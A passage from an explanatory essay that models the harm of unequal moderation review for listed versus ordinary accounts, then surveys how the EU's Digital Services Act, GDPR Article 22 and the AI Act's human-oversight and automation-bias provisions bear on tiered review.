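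Suppose that each post from a listed account has five times as many readers as one from an ordinary account, and that the harm of a mistake is proportional to the number of readers. If a wrongful removal from an ordinary account counts as one unit of harm, one from a listed account counts as five. The unequal split of reviews then causes 380 × 5 + 1,748 = 3,648 units of harm, while an equal split causes 1,064 × 5 + 1,064 = 6,384. This seems to justify giving listed accounts more review.

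But the violations on listed accounts have five times as many readers as well. Let w be the harm of leaving a violation up, compared with the harm of wrongly removing a post that has the same number of readers. Violations then add 5,295w units under the unequal split and 4,485w under the equal one. The unequal split does less harm overall only if

3,648 + 5,295w < 6,384 + 4,485w,

which means that w must be less than about 3.4. The number of readers doesn't affect this limit. If listed posts had 50 times as many readers instead of five, w would still have to be below 3.4, because a larger audience increases the benefit of a correct reversal and the harm of a mistaken one in the same proportion.

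A large following is therefore not enough to justify more protective review. For mild nudity or suspected spam, w is probably well below 3.4, so it makes sense to review popular accounts' posts before hiding them. For intimate images posted without consent, w must be far higher, so a huge audience is a reason to hide the post immediately and review it afterwards, as the Oversight Board recommended for the most serious suspected violations. Under Meta's lists, an account had the same guarantee whatever it had posted, so the type of suspected violation made no difference.

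Counting readers also leaves out how the mistake affects the person who posted. A trader who sells everything through one Instagram page could lose a month's income from a wrongful suspension, while a film star might barely notice. With chatbots, the stakes can change from one question to the next. A pharmacist may ask about a dangerous drug interaction while a patient waits, then ask for help with a birthday poem. Sorting individual cases by their stakes would serve people like the trader and the pharmacist better than sorting accounts.

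Companies also have their own interests to protect, as Meta's concern about complaints to its executives showed. OpenAI openly listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals in its October 2025 Model Spec. When an organisation says that one tier's mistakes do more harm than another's, it should say who is harmed.

A maximum error rate for every tier is easier to defend than equal rates. Suppose the platform in the example capped every group's false positive rate at 1.5%. Its reviewers would have to check 2,000 flags on ordinary accounts instead of 640. That would leave 5,040 reviews for listed accounts, whose false positive rate would rise from 0.4% to about 0.74%. That is still about half the rate for ordinary accounts, and the total number of wrongful removals would stay the same.

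The platform would have to set the maximum, and random audits would have to confirm that it stayed within that limit. It would also need a minimum chance of correction, such as a guarantee that anyone who loses an account can get a decision from a person with the power to apply every exception. Without that, the average could be acceptable even if the system made the wrong decision about some people every time.

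### What the law requires

European law already contains some minimum standards of this kind. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for everyone's fundamental rights. The terms must explain how the platform uses algorithms and human review. All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge, and must handle complaints in a "non-discriminatory" way. Qualified staff must supervise the results, and software can't decide a complaint by itself. Users can then go to an independent dispute body.

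These rules allow unequal review but make it harder to justify a tier based only on revenue. The Act creates a tier of its own by requiring platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from *trusted flaggers*. National regulators award this status to organisations that have relevant expertise and are independent of the platforms, and they can withdraw it. Trusted flaggers must also publish yearly reports. The conditions for this tier are public, whereas Meta let employees add names to a list that nobody outside the company could see.

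The largest platforms must also report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language. This comes close to requiring them to publish error rates by group, although they don't have to report listed and ordinary accounts separately. The Act's appeal rules were written for services that publish users' posts, so they help someone whose photograph Facebook removes more clearly than someone whose question a chatbot refuses.

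Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automatically refusing a loan clearly qualifies. Closing an account that someone's livelihood depends on might, but refusing a single prompt almost certainly wouldn't. Organisations may make decisions covered by the article only in limited circumstances, for example when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. But the article doesn't entitle them to a reviewer as skilled or as quick as the one a more valuable customer gets.

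The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which the European Commission expected to be 5–15% of AI systems on the market. These include many systems used in hiring, education and asylum decisions, but not ordinary chatbot conversations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains how the Act divides responsibility for human oversight. Article 14 requires the company that builds a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and to help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

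Laux and Ruschemeier think this division poorly matches the causes of automation bias, because many of them lie in how the user organisation arranges the work, while the duty about awareness falls on the builder. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, since proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on the machine requires knowing the right decision, and often nobody does. They point out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. A hospital could comply with Article 14 for two groups of patients and still review one group's cases far more carefully.

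These duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
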